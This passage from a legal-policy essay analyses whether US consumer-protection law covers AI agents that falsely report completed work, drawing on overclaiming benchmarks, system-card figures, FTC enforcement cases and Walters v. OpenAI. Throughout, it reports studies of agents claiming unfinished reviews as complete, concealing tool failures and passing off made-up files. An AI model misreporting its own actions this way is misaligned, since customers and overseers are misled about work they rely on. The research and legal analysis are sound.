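The 22.58% figure represents about 3,640 episodes, not 22.58% of sessions. Even if each episode had occurred in a different session, less than 18% of sessions would have contained a false report, and one session can contain several. But the study misses every false report that a developer believed, or noticed and fixed without comment. Those cases matter most for consumer law, because a person who objects straight away has not been misled for long.

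The sessions ran from September 2024 to April 2026, and the trend is hard to interpret. Objections of all kinds became less frequent per developer message, but inaccurate self-reporting made up a growing share of them. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward working code more than honest reporting because working code is easier to measure.

Most episodes did little lasting harm. In 90.5% of them, the developer lost time and trust, and only 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse. But these developers could recognise a failed test and had agreed to make their logs public. An ordinary customer might take longer to notice that something was wrong.

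Individual incidents can show what a serious failure looks like but not how often one happens, because a false report that no one notices does not become a known incident. The best-known example, the Replit case of July 2025, became public because Jason Lemkin noticed that something was wrong.

### What the developers report

Developers now measure some of this behaviour themselves and publish results in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's cards for its Claude 5 models report scores for "false completion claims", and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in its coding traffic.

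Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 appears to report a large improvement. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that reviewed the card, says Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries of its coding work at a rate of 4.6%, compared with 65.2% for the earlier Sonnet 4.6. In OverclaimBench, however, Fable 5 explicitly overclaimed in 39 of 100 runs. The two tests set different tasks, so the low figure may be accurate but a poor guide to long reviews.

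Not every new model improves on the last in every respect. Anthropic describes the later Mythos 5.1 as "less honest under pressure than recent Claude models", and gives the example that it more often follows instructions to assert things it knows to be false. This differs from a model claiming, unprompted, to have completed a task it hasn't, but it could matter if a business that deploys the model gives it such instructions.

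OpenAI's figure of 2.1% for deception by GPT-5 in representative ChatGPT conversations comes closest to a rate for ordinary use. But GPT-5 is more than a year old, and it probably had no action to report in many of those conversations, so the rate could be quite different for people who delegate real tasks.

### Comparing the rates

The table sets out the main figures with the group from which each percentage comes.

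| Setting | Rate | Percentage of what |
|---|---|---|
| Long file reviews (Smyth and colleagues) | 35.9% explicitly overclaimed | All 1,140 runs |
| Long file reviews (Smyth and colleagues) | 52.8% explicitly overclaimed | 774 incomplete reviews |
| Long file reviews, GPT-5.6 models only (Smyth and colleagues) | 48.4% explicitly overclaimed | 219 incomplete reviews |
| Broken file-reading tool (Guo and colleagues) | 62.5% did not report the failure | Tasks that were impossible for this reason |
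| Document that did not exist (Guo and colleagues) | 45.0% passed off a made-up file | Tasks that asked for the document |
| Visible tool failure (Zhu and colleagues) | 22.8% claimed success | 1,200 replies under ordinary instructions |
| Everyday tasks under pressure (Zhang and colleagues) | 0% to 24.8% deceptive, depending on the model | Runs with a firm verdict |
| Simulated customer service (Advani) | 35.6% claimed success | 1,730 failed runs |
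| Simulated customer service (Advani) | 6.2% claimed success after failing | All 9,876 runs |
| Real coding sessions (Tang and colleagues) | 22.58% involved inaccurate self-reporting | 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected |
| Conversations representative of ChatGPT use (OpenAI) | 2.1% deceptive, for GPT-5 | Conversations in the sample |

None of these figures is the share of all consumer requests that end in a false report. Several are percentages of failures, and converting them requires knowing how often agents fail at what consumers ask. Suppose an agent overclaims in half of the tasks it leaves unfinished. If it leaves 2% of ordinary requests unfinished, 1% of all requests will end in an overclaim. If it leaves 60% unfinished, 30% will.

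The figures that do cover all runs have a different problem. Researchers chose the tasks, picking long reviews, broken tools and misleading notices because these were likely to reveal misreporting. Consumers also make many requests that are short or involve no action, such as asking for a recipe or a draft email. The studies of real use avoid this problem, but Tang and colleagues could count only the false reports that developers challenged, and OpenAI counted a wider range of behaviour.

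A company could estimate the consumer rate much more accurately by randomly sampling its customers' requests and comparing each closing message with the transcript. Until a company does this and publishes the result, the most useful rate for a customer is the one from the most similar task. For the shop owner, that is the OverclaimBench rate, because checking 40 invoices is a file review. But even the benchmark's smallest tasks had 100 files, so the owner's risk may well be lower than 35.9%.

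## Whether the misrepresentation lies in the advertising or in the output

The shop owner could complain that the company advertised a reliable invoice checker and supplied an unreliable one, or that the agent's message "I checked all 40 invoices" was itself a false claim about a paid service, whatever the advertising said. The FTC has often brought the first kind of case against AI companies. The nearest precedents for the second kind are older cases about computer scans and privacy seals.

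### Deception in the advertising

Suppose the company's website promises that its agent "checks every invoice for duplicates". People at the company wrote that claim, and every customer could read it. An enforcer would have to show that the agent often skips invoices, and the message to the owner would be evidence of that regardless of who or what composed it.

The company would also need evidence for its promise. Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026) notes that the FTC expects companies to be able to back up their claims. A company that had never compared its agent's closing messages with the transcripts would struggle to do that. The comparison isn't especially hard, since Smyth and colleagues used software to count the files their agents had opened.

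A vaguer advertisement would make a weaker case. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, argues that slogans such as "Like an expert in your pocket" are puffery, meaning exaggeration that ordinary consumers don't take seriously. When an advertisement only implies a claim, the FTC can rely on the wording alone if it makes the implication reasonably clear. Otherwise, Sayyed points out, the FTC needs outside evidence of what consumers understood, such as a survey. An advertisement for an invoice checker probably implies that the agent's reports of its checking are true, because the product would be of little use otherwise. A slogan about a "tireless assistant" might not imply anything so definite.

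The FTC's case against DoNotPay concerned its advertising, which called the service "the world's first robot lawyer" and said that customers could "generate perfectly valid legal documents in no time". In a complaint announced in September 2024, the FTC alleged that the company had not tested whether its chatbot's output was as good as a human lawyer's, and had not hired or retained any lawyers. The FTC's order, made final in January 2025, required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. It also restricts the company's claims that the service can replace a professional.

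Another part of the DoNotPay complaint is closer to the invoice example. The company offered to check a small business's website for hundreds of violations of federal and state law, using only the customer's email address. The FTC alleged that this service did not work either. If the service had reported checking a shop's site and finding no violations, that report would have been much like "I checked all 40 invoices". But when the FTC announced the case, it objected to what DoNotPay had promised the service would do and did not mention any false report to a customer about a completed check.

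Workado advertised its AI Content Detector as "98 percent" accurate at telling whether a person or an AI had written a text. According to Law360's *FTC Requires Co. To Cease Inaccurate AI Detection Claims* (2025), independent testing put its accuracy on general-purpose content at 53%. Workado also said it had trained the tool on a wide range of material, but the FTC alleged that the company had tuned the underlying model only for academic writing. The FTC's order, which became final in August 2025, does not require Workado to pay anything, but it does require the company to have competent and reliable evidence for any claim about how well its products work, keep that evidence, notify eligible customers and file compliance reports.

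Air AI sold business coaching and a "conversational AI" product to entrepreneurs and small businesses. In August 2025, the FTC alleged that the company had deceptively claimed that the product could replace human customer service staff and that buyers would earn back tens of thousands of dollars. The FTC also challenged the company's refund guarantees, according to National Law Review's *Company Banned from Marketing Business Opportunities to Settle FTC Charges* (2026). The March 2026 settlement included an $18 million judgment, but the FTC agreed to suspend all but $50,000 because Air AI's operators could not pay most of it. The operators also accepted a ban on selling business opportunities and on making false claims about any goods or services.

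In all three cases, the alleged deception was in what the company said about its product. Workado is the clearest example. If its detector was right only 53% of the time on general text, nearly half of its verdicts on that text were false statements to its users. The FTC could have tried to treat each false verdict as a misrepresentation, but it challenged the advertised performance instead.

The FTC probably came closest to challenging an AI product's output in the Rytr case. It alleged that Rytr's software filled customer reviews with specific details that the user had never supplied. Even there, it charged Rytr with giving subscribers the means to deceive other people and with unfairly filling the market with fake reviews. The commissioners approved the complaint 3–2. Andrew Ferguson, who voted no, chaired the agency when it later set the order aside.

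Challenging the company's advertising might not protect the shop owner. The company could truthfully advertise that its agent finds 95% of the duplicates in the invoices it opens, without disclosing how often the agent reports opening invoices it skipped. An order like Workado's might not fix this either, because the company could comply by dropping the 95% figure and still sell the same agent.

### Deception in the agent's message

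The owner can also argue, without relying on any advertisement, that the output itself was deceptive. "I checked all 40 invoices" is an express, false statement of fact, and the owner read it just before deciding to pay the supplier. The test in the FTC's 1983 letter covers failure to perform promised services as well as advertising. If a bookkeeper employed by the company had opened only 22 of the invoices and written the same sentence, the company would have had trouble denying that it had misled the owner.

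This argument would also apply to a company whose advertising was too vague to be false. Because the agent's claim is express, nobody needs a survey to establish what it means. The FTC normally presumes that express claims are material, as Sayyed notes, but is more cautious about some implied claims.

The difficulty with a false report in an AI system's output is that no person wrote it. The FTC has acted before against false reports generated by much simpler software. In March 2019 it sued the retailer Office Depot and its software supplier, Support.com, over a free check that shop staff ran on customers' computers. The check began with four questions, such as whether the computer had become slow or was showing pop-up advertisements. According to the complaint, a yes to any of them made the program report symptoms of malware, whatever the scan found. Staff then used the report to sell repairs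 that could cost hundreds of dollars. Office Depot agreed to pay $25 million and Support.com $10 million.

In March 2024 two companies based in Cyprus, Restoro and Reimage, agreed to pay $26 million over a similar scheme. The FTC alleged that they used pop-ups imitating Microsoft Windows warnings to persuade people to run a scan. The scan reported performance or security problems regardless of the computer's condition. The companies used these results to sell repair software and, by phone, more expensive technical help.

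These cases support the shop owner in one important respect. The FTC alleged that the companies had deceived people through reports that a program generated for each customer, without an employee writing them. A company that sells an AI agent would therefore find it hard to argue that software-generated statements can never be its own representations.

But the scan programs in Office Depot's shops behaved as people had designed them to, and ticking a box produced a malware warning every time. No one at the agent's company wrote a rule that prints "I checked all 40 invoices" after the agent has opened 22, and on another day the same agent might report its work correctly. The false scan results also had an obvious commercial purpose, which was to sell repairs. A false report of a finished task might keep a customer subscribed, but it leads to no comparable sale.

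Office Depot also had warnings. The FTC alleged that employees had complained about the program since at least 2012, and that the stores kept using it until late 2016. These warnings may be more relevant to AI agents than the fixed rule is. Since developers now measure false claims of completion, a company that keeps selling an agent for long reviews may know that some of the agent's reports will be false. Whether deception requires such knowledge is a separate question.

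The scan cases also differ from the invoice example because the main falsehood was about the state of the customer's computer, though the reports did imply that the scan had found the problem. TRUSTe, a company that sold privacy seals for websites to display, is the better precedent for a false claim that a check took place. It told the public that it rechecked every certified site each year. In November 2014 the FTC alleged that it had failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 and to stop misrepresenting its certification process.

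TRUSTe's false claim is nearly the same as the overclaim about the invoices. TRUSTe did some of the checks and claimed to have done them all. The missing checks made its claim false whether or not the unchecked websites had mistreated anyone's data, just as "I checked all 40 invoices" would be false even if the 18 unchecked invoices contained no duplicate. In both cases, people relied on the checker because they could not easily check for themselves.

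However, TRUSTe does not help determine who made the statement, because people at the company both wrote the claim about annual checks and ran the process that missed them. The claim was addressed to everyone, so the case is closer in form to DoNotPay than to a case about a message that software generates for one customer.

An enforcer would therefore have to combine the precedents. Office Depot and Restoro support the view that a software-generated report can be a company's deception, and TRUSTe supports the view that it is deceptive to claim a check that was never performed. The combined argument is reasonable, but none of the cases involved a falsehood that nobody had designed or known about. It would be most persuasive against a company that had seen in testing that its agent overstated what it had done and sold it unchanged, and least persuasive if the false report came from a new fault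 that the company fixed as soon as it appeared.

All these companies settled, so the cases show what the FTC was prepared to allege but not what a court would accept at trial. The FTC would be unlikely to sue over one message to one shop owner. It would more probably allege a practice of selling an agent that regularly tells customers it has done work it has not done.

The company might reply that the market can deal with the problem. Under the 1983 letter, the FTC looks closely before issuing a complaint about products that are inexpensive, often bought and easy to evaluate, because their sellers have good reason to be honest. Sayyed thinks many general-purpose AI services fit this description, but accepts that some outputs are harder to evaluate than others. A closing message about 40 invoices is harder to evaluate than a draft email, because the customer can't tell from the message alone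 how many files the agent opened.

### The FTC's draft statement

The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (July 2026) connects the advertising to the output. Under the proposal, a company may deceive consumers by steering its system's output in ways they would not reasonably expect. The company's marketing creates consumers' expectations, so steering the output against those expectations makes the marketing false.

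The draft has a political purpose that has little to do with AI systems misreporting their actions. President Trump ordered the FTC to produce it in December 2025, as part of an effort to override state AI laws. The FTC's announcement (2026) describes companies that distort outputs for "undisclosed ideological objectives" and singles out Colorado's AI law as one that appears to force such changes. The commissioners voted 2–0 to approve the draft for comment.

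Spencer Fane's lawyers thought the FTC might adopt a final version of its policy statement by autumn, but as of early December 2026 it does not appear to have done so. A policy statement is normally the least binding form of agency guidance, according to BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026). Frankfurt Kurnit (2026) adds that this one would not create new legal obligations by itself. It would still show which cases the FTC wants to bring.

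In the draft, the FTC starts from the claim that AI companies have told the public their systems "aim to produce the best output possible given technological and resource constraints". PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) lists some of the marketing that the FTC quotes, including Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI's of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion". The FTC infers from such claims that consumers expect a system to pursue the aims they give it.

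The FTC concludes that companies that "steer the outputs of their AI systems toward unexpected objectives" are likely to be deceiving consumers, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC Takes Aim at AI Accuracy* (2026). The FTC considers the marketing claims material because consumers use them to judge which system suits their purpose. Its main example is a company that secretly trains a model to alter factual answers in order to correct "historical injustices". The company's motive makes no difference, but a sufficiently prominent disclosure could prevent the deception.

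This goes further than the complaints against DoNotPay, Workado and Air AI. Inside Privacy (2026) observes that the FTC's earlier AI work mostly concerned claims about what a product could do, whereas the draft concerns the objectives a company designs its system to pursue. According to Steptoe, the FTC infers what consumers expect partly from the fact that companies sell AI systems as tools for solving problems. On that reasoning, a company that sells an invoice checker represents that the product will try to check invoices, even if its advertising says little else.

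Sayyed objects that the FTC has inferred one implied promise for a whole industry from the varied marketing of several companies. This seems a fair criticism of the draft's broadest claim. A case about the invoice agent would need a much narrower inference, that one company's description of one service creates an expectation that the service will report its work truthfully.

### Hallucination or steering

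The FTC's draft policy statement treats hallucinations differently from intentional steering. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, the FTC does not believe that wrong outputs caused by technological limitations raise Section 5 issues "in and of themselves". Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) describes the FTC's target as intentional steering built into a system's design. The law firms' summaries mention no category for an agent that misreports its own work.

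An agent's false statement that "I checked all 40 invoices" is not a hallucination in the narrow sense, but the FTC seems to use the word for any wrong output that results from the limits of the technology. A company would argue that a false action report fits that description because the company did not want its agent to overclaim, it would remove the behaviour if it could, and no developer has yet found a way to train it out completely. The FTC's examples of steering, such as building in "equity" goals or avoiding politically sensitive topics, all involve a company that wanted the output to change.

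But the agents in OverclaimBench had a record of which files they had opened and could have reported it accurately, whereas a model that gives the wrong date for a battle may not have the right one. Some false reports are also easy to prevent, as Sethi and colleagues showed with their status line. If a few extra lines of instructions would usually prevent an error, "technological limitation" is a poor description of it.

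The draft's allowance for "resource constraints" has a similar weakness. If the company limits its agent to 22 files per task to save money, that might explain why the agent left 18 of 40 invoices unopened, and a customer on a cheap plan might even expect this. The limit does not explain why the agent reported checking all 40, since an accurate message would have cost no more to produce.

How the FTC classified a false report would probably depend on its cause. If a harness bug ended the task before any tool ran, nobody steered the output, but a bug the company could fix is hardly a limit of the technology either. If a deployer told its agent always to report that a task was complete, that would be steering in the draft's sense, because the company would have put reassuring the customer ahead of giving the true report the customer wanted. The most difficult case is a model whose training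 rewarded the appearance of success. The developer chose the reward but presumably not the false reports that resulted, and whether that amounts to a design choice is a question that belongs with the law on intent and knowledge.

Under the current draft, the FTC would probably treat most false reports by AI systems about their own actions as more like hallucinations than steering, unless it had evidence that the company had chosen the behaviour or knowingly kept it. But the draft is a poor guide here because it was written to address concerns about ideology.

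One common criticism of the draft does not apply to an AI system's false reports of its own actions. ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) argues that the FTC misunderstands what "accurate" means for an AI system, and Arnold & Porter expects industry to object that the term has no clear definition. The number of invoices an agent opened is a matter of record, whereas advice about a marriage or an essay on a disputed event may have no single accurate version.

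Sayyed proposes limiting the theory to statements that someone can verify, such as whether a system "consulted identified sources". "I checked all 40 invoices" is such a statement. But Sayyed also wants the FTC to keep and expand the exception for hallucinations, so a final version that followed the whole proposal could apply the theory to false action reports and then exempt many of them.

There is also more evidence that AI systems misreport their own actions than that companies secretly train models to distort facts, which is the conduct the FTC has in mind. Researchers have documented false action reports in thousands of test runs and real coding sessions. Sayyed complains that the draft's main support for the claim about secret training is a single news story about an employee's remarks.

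The exception for hallucinations would not bind a state attorney general or a private plaintiff. Consumer Finance Monitor contrasts the draft with stricter 2023 guidance from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that oversees consumer lending and banking. The bureau warned that a wrong answer from a financial institution's chatbot may violate the law if the law requires the institution to give accurate information. The warning would not cover the invoice agent, whose company probably has no such duty, but it shows that regulators do not always excuse an error just because a chatbot made it.

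Even if the FTC adopted the exception unchanged, a company could still be liable for what it said about the errors. Arnold & Porter notes that misrepresenting the likelihood or frequency of hallucinations may be deceptive under the draft. Suppose a company sells an agent for long file reviews and advertises that the underlying model showed no deception in a published test. The statement could be true but misleading, because a model with a perfect record in *AgentDecept*, such as Claude Opus 5, can still overclaim often in long reviews. Spencer Fane notes that the FTC's deception test covers half-truths as well as false statements. Such a case would again be about advertising, and would not require a ruling on whether the agent's own sentence was the company's representation.

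## Whether a reasonable user is misled, and whether it affects a decision

Even if a court accepts that "I checked all 40 invoices" is the company's own statement, an enforcer trying to prove deception must still show that the statement is likely to mislead a customer acting reasonably and that it is material. On the first point, the company will rely on the notice many AI products display that AI can make mistakes.

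### What a reasonable customer takes the message to mean

The FTC judges a statement by its net impression, the overall message people would take from it in context. In its 1983 letter, the FTC quoted an earlier case about encyclopedia sales, in which it had looked for the "net impression that it is likely to make on the general populace". The express claim "I checked all 40 invoices" clearly means that the agent examined each one. The company might have an argument if its agent had searched all 40 files for matching invoice numbers and called that a check, but not when the agent skipped 18 of them.

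Net impression matters more when the agent writes a long report. Suppose the report is headed "Invoice review complete: no duplicates", and a table near the end lists the 22 files the agent opened. A careful reader could work out from the table that 18 files are missing, but most people would read only the heading. According to PPC Land, the FTC relies in its 2026 draft on cases holding that an accurate paragraph further down the page does not cure a misleading headline.

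Showing that a reasonable user is misled takes more argument when the agent just doesn't mention the invoices it left unopened. "I found no duplicates" could mean there are none among the 40 invoices, or none among those the agent opened. Under the 1983 letter, if reasonable people could take a statement in more than one way, the seller is liable for any of those meanings that is false. The owner asked about 40 invoices and would reasonably take the answer to cover all of them.

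An enforcer could also call the silence an omission, since the agent left out something the owner needed to know. The FTC can sometimes presume that an omission will leave people with a false belief, but at other times it needs evidence of what they believed, which may require a survey. Whether a presumption is fair here probably depends on what the owner asked for. It seems fair if the owner asked the agent to check every invoice, and fairer still if the owner asked it to explain what it had covered, as the prompts in OverclaimBench did. If the owner had only written "have a look through these", silence about the other 18 would be less clearly misleading.

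Under the 1983 letter, when a company aims a practice at a particular group, the FTC also considers how a reasonable member of that group would respond. It would judge a drug advertisement aimed at doctors by what doctors know. The invoice checker is aimed at shop owners, who are used to software that reports correctly on what it has done, such as "40 files uploaded" or "40 pages printed", and have probably never seen a transcript. A count of invoices looks like one of these reports, even though a language model composed it. A shop owner may well have heard that chatbots get facts wrong and still see no reason to doubt the count.

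The company can't escape by showing that one particular owner was suspicious, because the FTC does not have to prove actual deception.

### Whether "AI can make mistakes" is enough

The company argues that every user has seen the warning, so no reasonable user would treat an unverified output as fact. Its best support is *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case. Judge Tracie Cason of the Superior Court of Gwinnett County, Georgia, decided the case on May 19, 2025, according to Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* (2025).

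Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) sets out the facts. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit that a gun rights group, the Second Amendment Foundation, had brought against Washington State's attorney general. The summary was accurate when Riehl pasted in parts of the complaint, but when he supplied a link instead, ChatGPT replied that it could not read documents on the internet. He kept trying, and ChatGPT invented a different lawsuit, in which the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling the foundation's money. Riehl established within an hour and a half that this was false, but Walters still sued OpenAI.

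ChatGPT also misreported its own actions in the conversation. According to OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024), ChatGPT said it had reviewed the document, then gave its first false summary. It later answered "yes" when Riehl asked whether it could read the link, though the version he was using had no internet connection. But Walters sued over the accusation of embezzlement, so the court did not have to decide whether a reasonable person would have believed that ChatGPT had read the complaint.

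The judge ruled for OpenAI on three grounds. First, a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as stating "actual facts" about Walters, because ChatGPT had displayed a message that it could not open the link, OpenAI had given repeated warnings, and Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT's output was sometimes made up. Second, Walters had no evidence of negligence, let alone of the greater fault that public figures must prove. Third, he admitted that he had suffered no harm.

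One trial court issued this ruling, on an unusually weak claim. For that reason, Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, thinks it offers only limited insight. He adds that if such disclaimers are enough to defeat liability, lawsuits over defamatory AI output have little chance of success. The think tank AEI welcomes the result because it gives AI companies a reason to be open about their products' faults.

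Defamation law protects the person a statement is about, while consumer law, including Section 5, protects the people who read it. Riehl was the reader, and his disbelief counted heavily against Walters's claim because an accusation he did not believe could hardly have damaged Walters's reputation with him. Under Section 5, an enforcer would ask how the company's messages are likely to affect reasonable customers in general, and most of them would not be in Riehl's position. He had the real complaint and already knew roughly what was in it. ChatGPT had also told him, truthfully, that it could not open the link, whereas nothing in the invoice agent's message would give the shop owner reason to doubt it.

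The reasoning about warnings does carry over. If a prominent warning can stop a reasonable reader from taking an output as fact, it might also stop a reasonable customer from being misled. In *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, Tedone (2026) doubts that warnings will keep having this effect, because people who trust AI more will treat its outputs as facts whatever the warning says. A company that advertises its agent as reliable encourages that trust.

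The FTC is also stricter about disclaimers than the Georgia court was. Its 2016 enforcement statement requires qualifying information to be prominent and clear enough to overcome the misleading impression. Sayyed, who criticises much of the 2026 draft, agrees with it that a disclaimer buried in the terms of service is inadequate and that fine print does not cure a prominent contrary impression. These rules are long-standing, so they would apply to the invoice agent even though the draft is about steering.

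Data Privacy and Security Insider's *FTC Frames AI Output Steering as a Potential Section 5 Risk* (2026) reports that, under the FTC's draft, a disclosure must be strong enough to counter any contrary impression from the product's design or marketing. The further a product departs from what customers expect, the more prominent and persistent the disclosure has to be. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* adds that the FTC thinks general or boilerplate disclaimers are unlikely to be enough.

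OpenAI's warning to Riehl stayed on the screen, directly below the box he typed in, and read "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". Such a warning may not help a company defend a false action report. Read literally, it covers the number of invoices an agent opened, since that is a fact, but most people would take it to be about the answers. A shop owner who hires a bookkeeper would expect the bookkeeper to miss a duplicate now and then, but not to report opening invoices that were still in their envelopes.

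Riehl's testimony offers a little support for this distinction. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that he suspected at one point that ChatGPT was describing a different lawsuit against Walters, which it had found in non-public files. OpenAI argues that no reasonable user could have thought so. But Riehl was an experienced and sceptical user who had seen the warnings many times, and he was ready to entertain a false idea of what the system had been doing even while he doubted its answer. This is only one man's recollection, but a survey could test whether other users respond similarly.

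This kind of warning is also an odd defense for a product sold to do checking. OpenAI told users in its terms to evaluate the accuracy of outputs, including by human review, and the Georgia court thought a reasonable user like Riehl would not have believed the accusation without trying to verify it. To verify "I checked all 40 invoices" without a transcript, the owner would have to open the invoices, which is the job the owner paid the agent to do. The message also suggests that the recommended checking has already been done.

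A specific warning would give the company a better defence. If the company stated beside every closing message that the agent sometimes claims to have read files it has not opened, a customer would find it hard to claim surprise. But few companies would want to display that warning while advertising a reliable invoice checker, and showing the number of files opened would be more useful to the customer.

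Under existing rules, then, a general warning should help a company more when its AI system gives a wrong answer than when the system makes an express false claim about work the company was paid to do. No court has yet decided this point.

### Whether users check

According to the FTC's draft, consumers accept AI outputs without fact-checking them over 90% of the time, but the evidence for this figure is weaker than the draft implies. If the figure were right, it would suggest that warnings have little effect on what people do.

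Sayyed's comment shows that the FTC took the figure from a *Forbes* column by Ted Ladd, published on March 5, 2026. The column's headline attributed to Anthropic the claim that 91% of users do not fact-check AI. The original source appears to be Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026), in which 8.7% of conversations showed the user checking facts and 91.3% did not.

The researchers studied 9,830 Claude.ai conversations from one week in January 2026, all with several turns. They excluded greetings, test messages and other trivial exchanges. They used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4, to screen each conversation for 11 kinds of behaviour, including "checks facts and claims that matter".

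The 8.7% figure is a share of conversations, not of users or outputs, and it covers only what people typed. Someone who read an answer, opened a textbook and found that Claude was right would count as not having checked. So would someone who already knew the answer, or who was writing a poem and had no facts to check. Anthropic warns that the sample probably leans towards early adopters and that the study misses checks made outside the chat. The true rate must be higher than 8.7%, but the study can't show by how much.

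Users visibly checked facts in 5.5% of conversations where Claude produced something such as a document or code, compared with 9.2% of other conversations. Anthropic suggests that polished work may look as if it needs no further questions, but people may also test code or show a draft to a colleague without mentioning it in the chat. If the first explanation is right, a customer who receives an agent's polished report on 40 invoices is less likely than usual to question it.

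For Anthropic's *How people check Claude's work*, published in September 2026, an AI interviewer questioned 129 people who had signed up for Anthropic's courses. About half (51%) described checking Claude's work against something outside the conversation, such as a source document, a test or another person. The most common barrier they named was not knowing the subject well enough. Those who answered a short survey rated their confidence at 3.9 out of 5 for knowing when to verify, 3.7 for judging whether work was correct, and 3.5 for judging whether it was complete. An overclaim misstates how complete the work is. The average shop owner may well find completeness harder to judge than these people did, since they were mostly daily users who had chosen to take a course.

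Surveys of the wider public give different results. In National Law Review's *Nearly 80% of Americans Make Decisions Based on AI*, 17.4% of AI users said they always verify AI-generated information and about 12% said they rarely or never do. In F-Secure's *Consumer AI Survey April 2026* (2026), which covered 1,500 people in the United States and Britain, 35.5% said they rarely or never check confident answers. The gap between 12% and 35.5% suggests that the wording of the question matters a lot. People also tend to overstate good habits in surveys, and records of behaviour suggest that they check even less than they say. In its comment on the draft, FDD (2026), another think tank, cites research finding that people click on the sources cited in an AI search summary only 1% of the time.

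A company could also point to the F-Secure survey, in which 89.5% of people felt that they were responsible for checking. This suggests that people have understood the general warning. But someone can accept that answers need checking without expecting an agent to report work it didn't do. None of these studies measured how often customers compare an agent's closing message with the record of what it did, which would matter most in a case about the invoice agent.

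Evidence that people rely on AI does not prove that their reliance is reasonable or show what they expect of it. Sayyed argues against the FTC that consumers might accept outputs unchecked without holding any view about how a company trained its model. That objection has less force when an AI system misreports its own actions, because the belief at issue is much simpler. An owner who pays the supplier after reading "I checked all 40 invoices" presumably believes that the agent checked them. Slashdot's *'Cognitive Surrender' Leads AI Users To Abandon Logical Thinking, Research Finds* reports on experiments into what researchers call "cognitive surrender." The researchers say that deferring to an AI system is not inherently irrational, since a good enough system could outperform the person using it. Relying on an agent to count files seems easier to defend than relying on it for medical advice.

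### Whether the false report is material

*Deceptive and Unfair Practices* explains that the FTC presumes every express claim is material, meaning likely to affect what customers choose or do, but a company can rebut the presumption. According to the trade magazine F&I and Showroom, the FTC presumes this because an advertiser would not make an express claim unless it meant to influence buyers.

That reason fits an AI agent badly, and a company could fairly argue that the presumption should not cover sentences that no person chose. The argument probably would not protect the company, though, because the FTC also presumes materiality for claims and omissions that significantly involve a product's central characteristics. Few things are more central to an invoice checker than whether it checked the invoices. This second presumption would also help an enforcer whose case rests on an omission.

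Even without a presumption, materiality would be easy to prove. If the message had read "I checked 22 of the 40", the owner could have told the agent to finish, opened the other 18 by hand, or asked for a refund, all of which are decisions about the service.

The statement is material whether or not the unopened invoices contained a duplicate. The owner had to decide whether to trust the result before anyone knew, and an accurate message would have affected that decision. If there was no duplicate, the loss would be smaller, and perhaps the remedy would be too.

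Some false reports are immaterial. Suppose the folder also contains an image of the shop's logo, and the agent says it read all 41 files when it skipped the image. No sensible owner would act differently on learning the truth. The same is true if the agent says it ran a search twice when it ran it only once, and a second run would have returned the same result. This exception is narrow because few files, and no invoices, are so obviously irrelevant that someone could dismiss them unopened.

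Whether a misreport affects a decision also depends on the purpose of the task. An owner looking for duplicates needs every invoice checked. A traveller who reads "I compared 40 hotels and this one suits you best" may only want a decent hotel, and might book the same room after learning that the agent had compared only 22. But some travellers would have kept looking, so a company would struggle to show that the number made no difference.

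OverclaimBench counted a review as incomplete if the agent left even one file unopened, so some of the overclaims might be too trivial to support a legal claim. Others came from agents that had opened very little of the material.

### Expert users with access to the transcript

The answer could change if the company sells its agent to software developers and displays every tool call as it happens. The FTC would ask what a reasonable developer would believe. Many developers know that coding agents sometimes claim success too early, and developers in the sessions Tang and colleagues studied often objected when this happened. If such customers routinely read the tool calls before acting, the agent's closing message may have little effect on their decisions, and the company has a fair argument that the message is neither misleading nor material.

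However, a user who has access to a transcript may not read it. An agent that reviews 221 files can leave a record of many hundreds of steps, and the closing message is meant to save the user from going through them. A developer who reads "I reviewed every file" has less reason to open the log than one who is told nothing about coverage. An explicit claim to have reviewed more files than the agent did could therefore still mislead a reasonable expert, while failing to mention skipped files is less likely to, particularly if the screen shows a running count of the files opened.

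The design of the product may matter more than the customer's skill. Even a shop owner can quickly check a count that stays in view, while a log hidden behind a menu may be little help to an engineer in a hurry. If the company sells the same agent to both groups, it can't answer a claim that it misled shop owners by pointing to what engineers know.

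## Whether the company must have intended or known of the falsehood

A deception claim under Section 5 requires no proof of intent. If an AI system misled the owner by reporting "I checked all 40 invoices", the company cannot defeat the claim by arguing that a language model cannot lie, or that nobody at the company wanted the false message or knew of it. What the company knew can still affect whether it has to pay, and how much.

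Proving that a model lied requires showing what it believed and that it set out to make the user believe otherwise. Some researchers try to do this. According to Smyth and colleagues, researchers testing honesty first elicit a model's belief and then press the model to contradict it, while those studying scheming give the model a goal to protect or a misdeed to conceal. OverclaimBench uses neither method, but it shows that agents' statements conflicted with records the agents had. Those statements could be lies, or they could come from a habit of ending a review with the kind of sentence that usually ends one, but an enforcer bringing a deception case doesn't have to decide which.

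### Deception without intent

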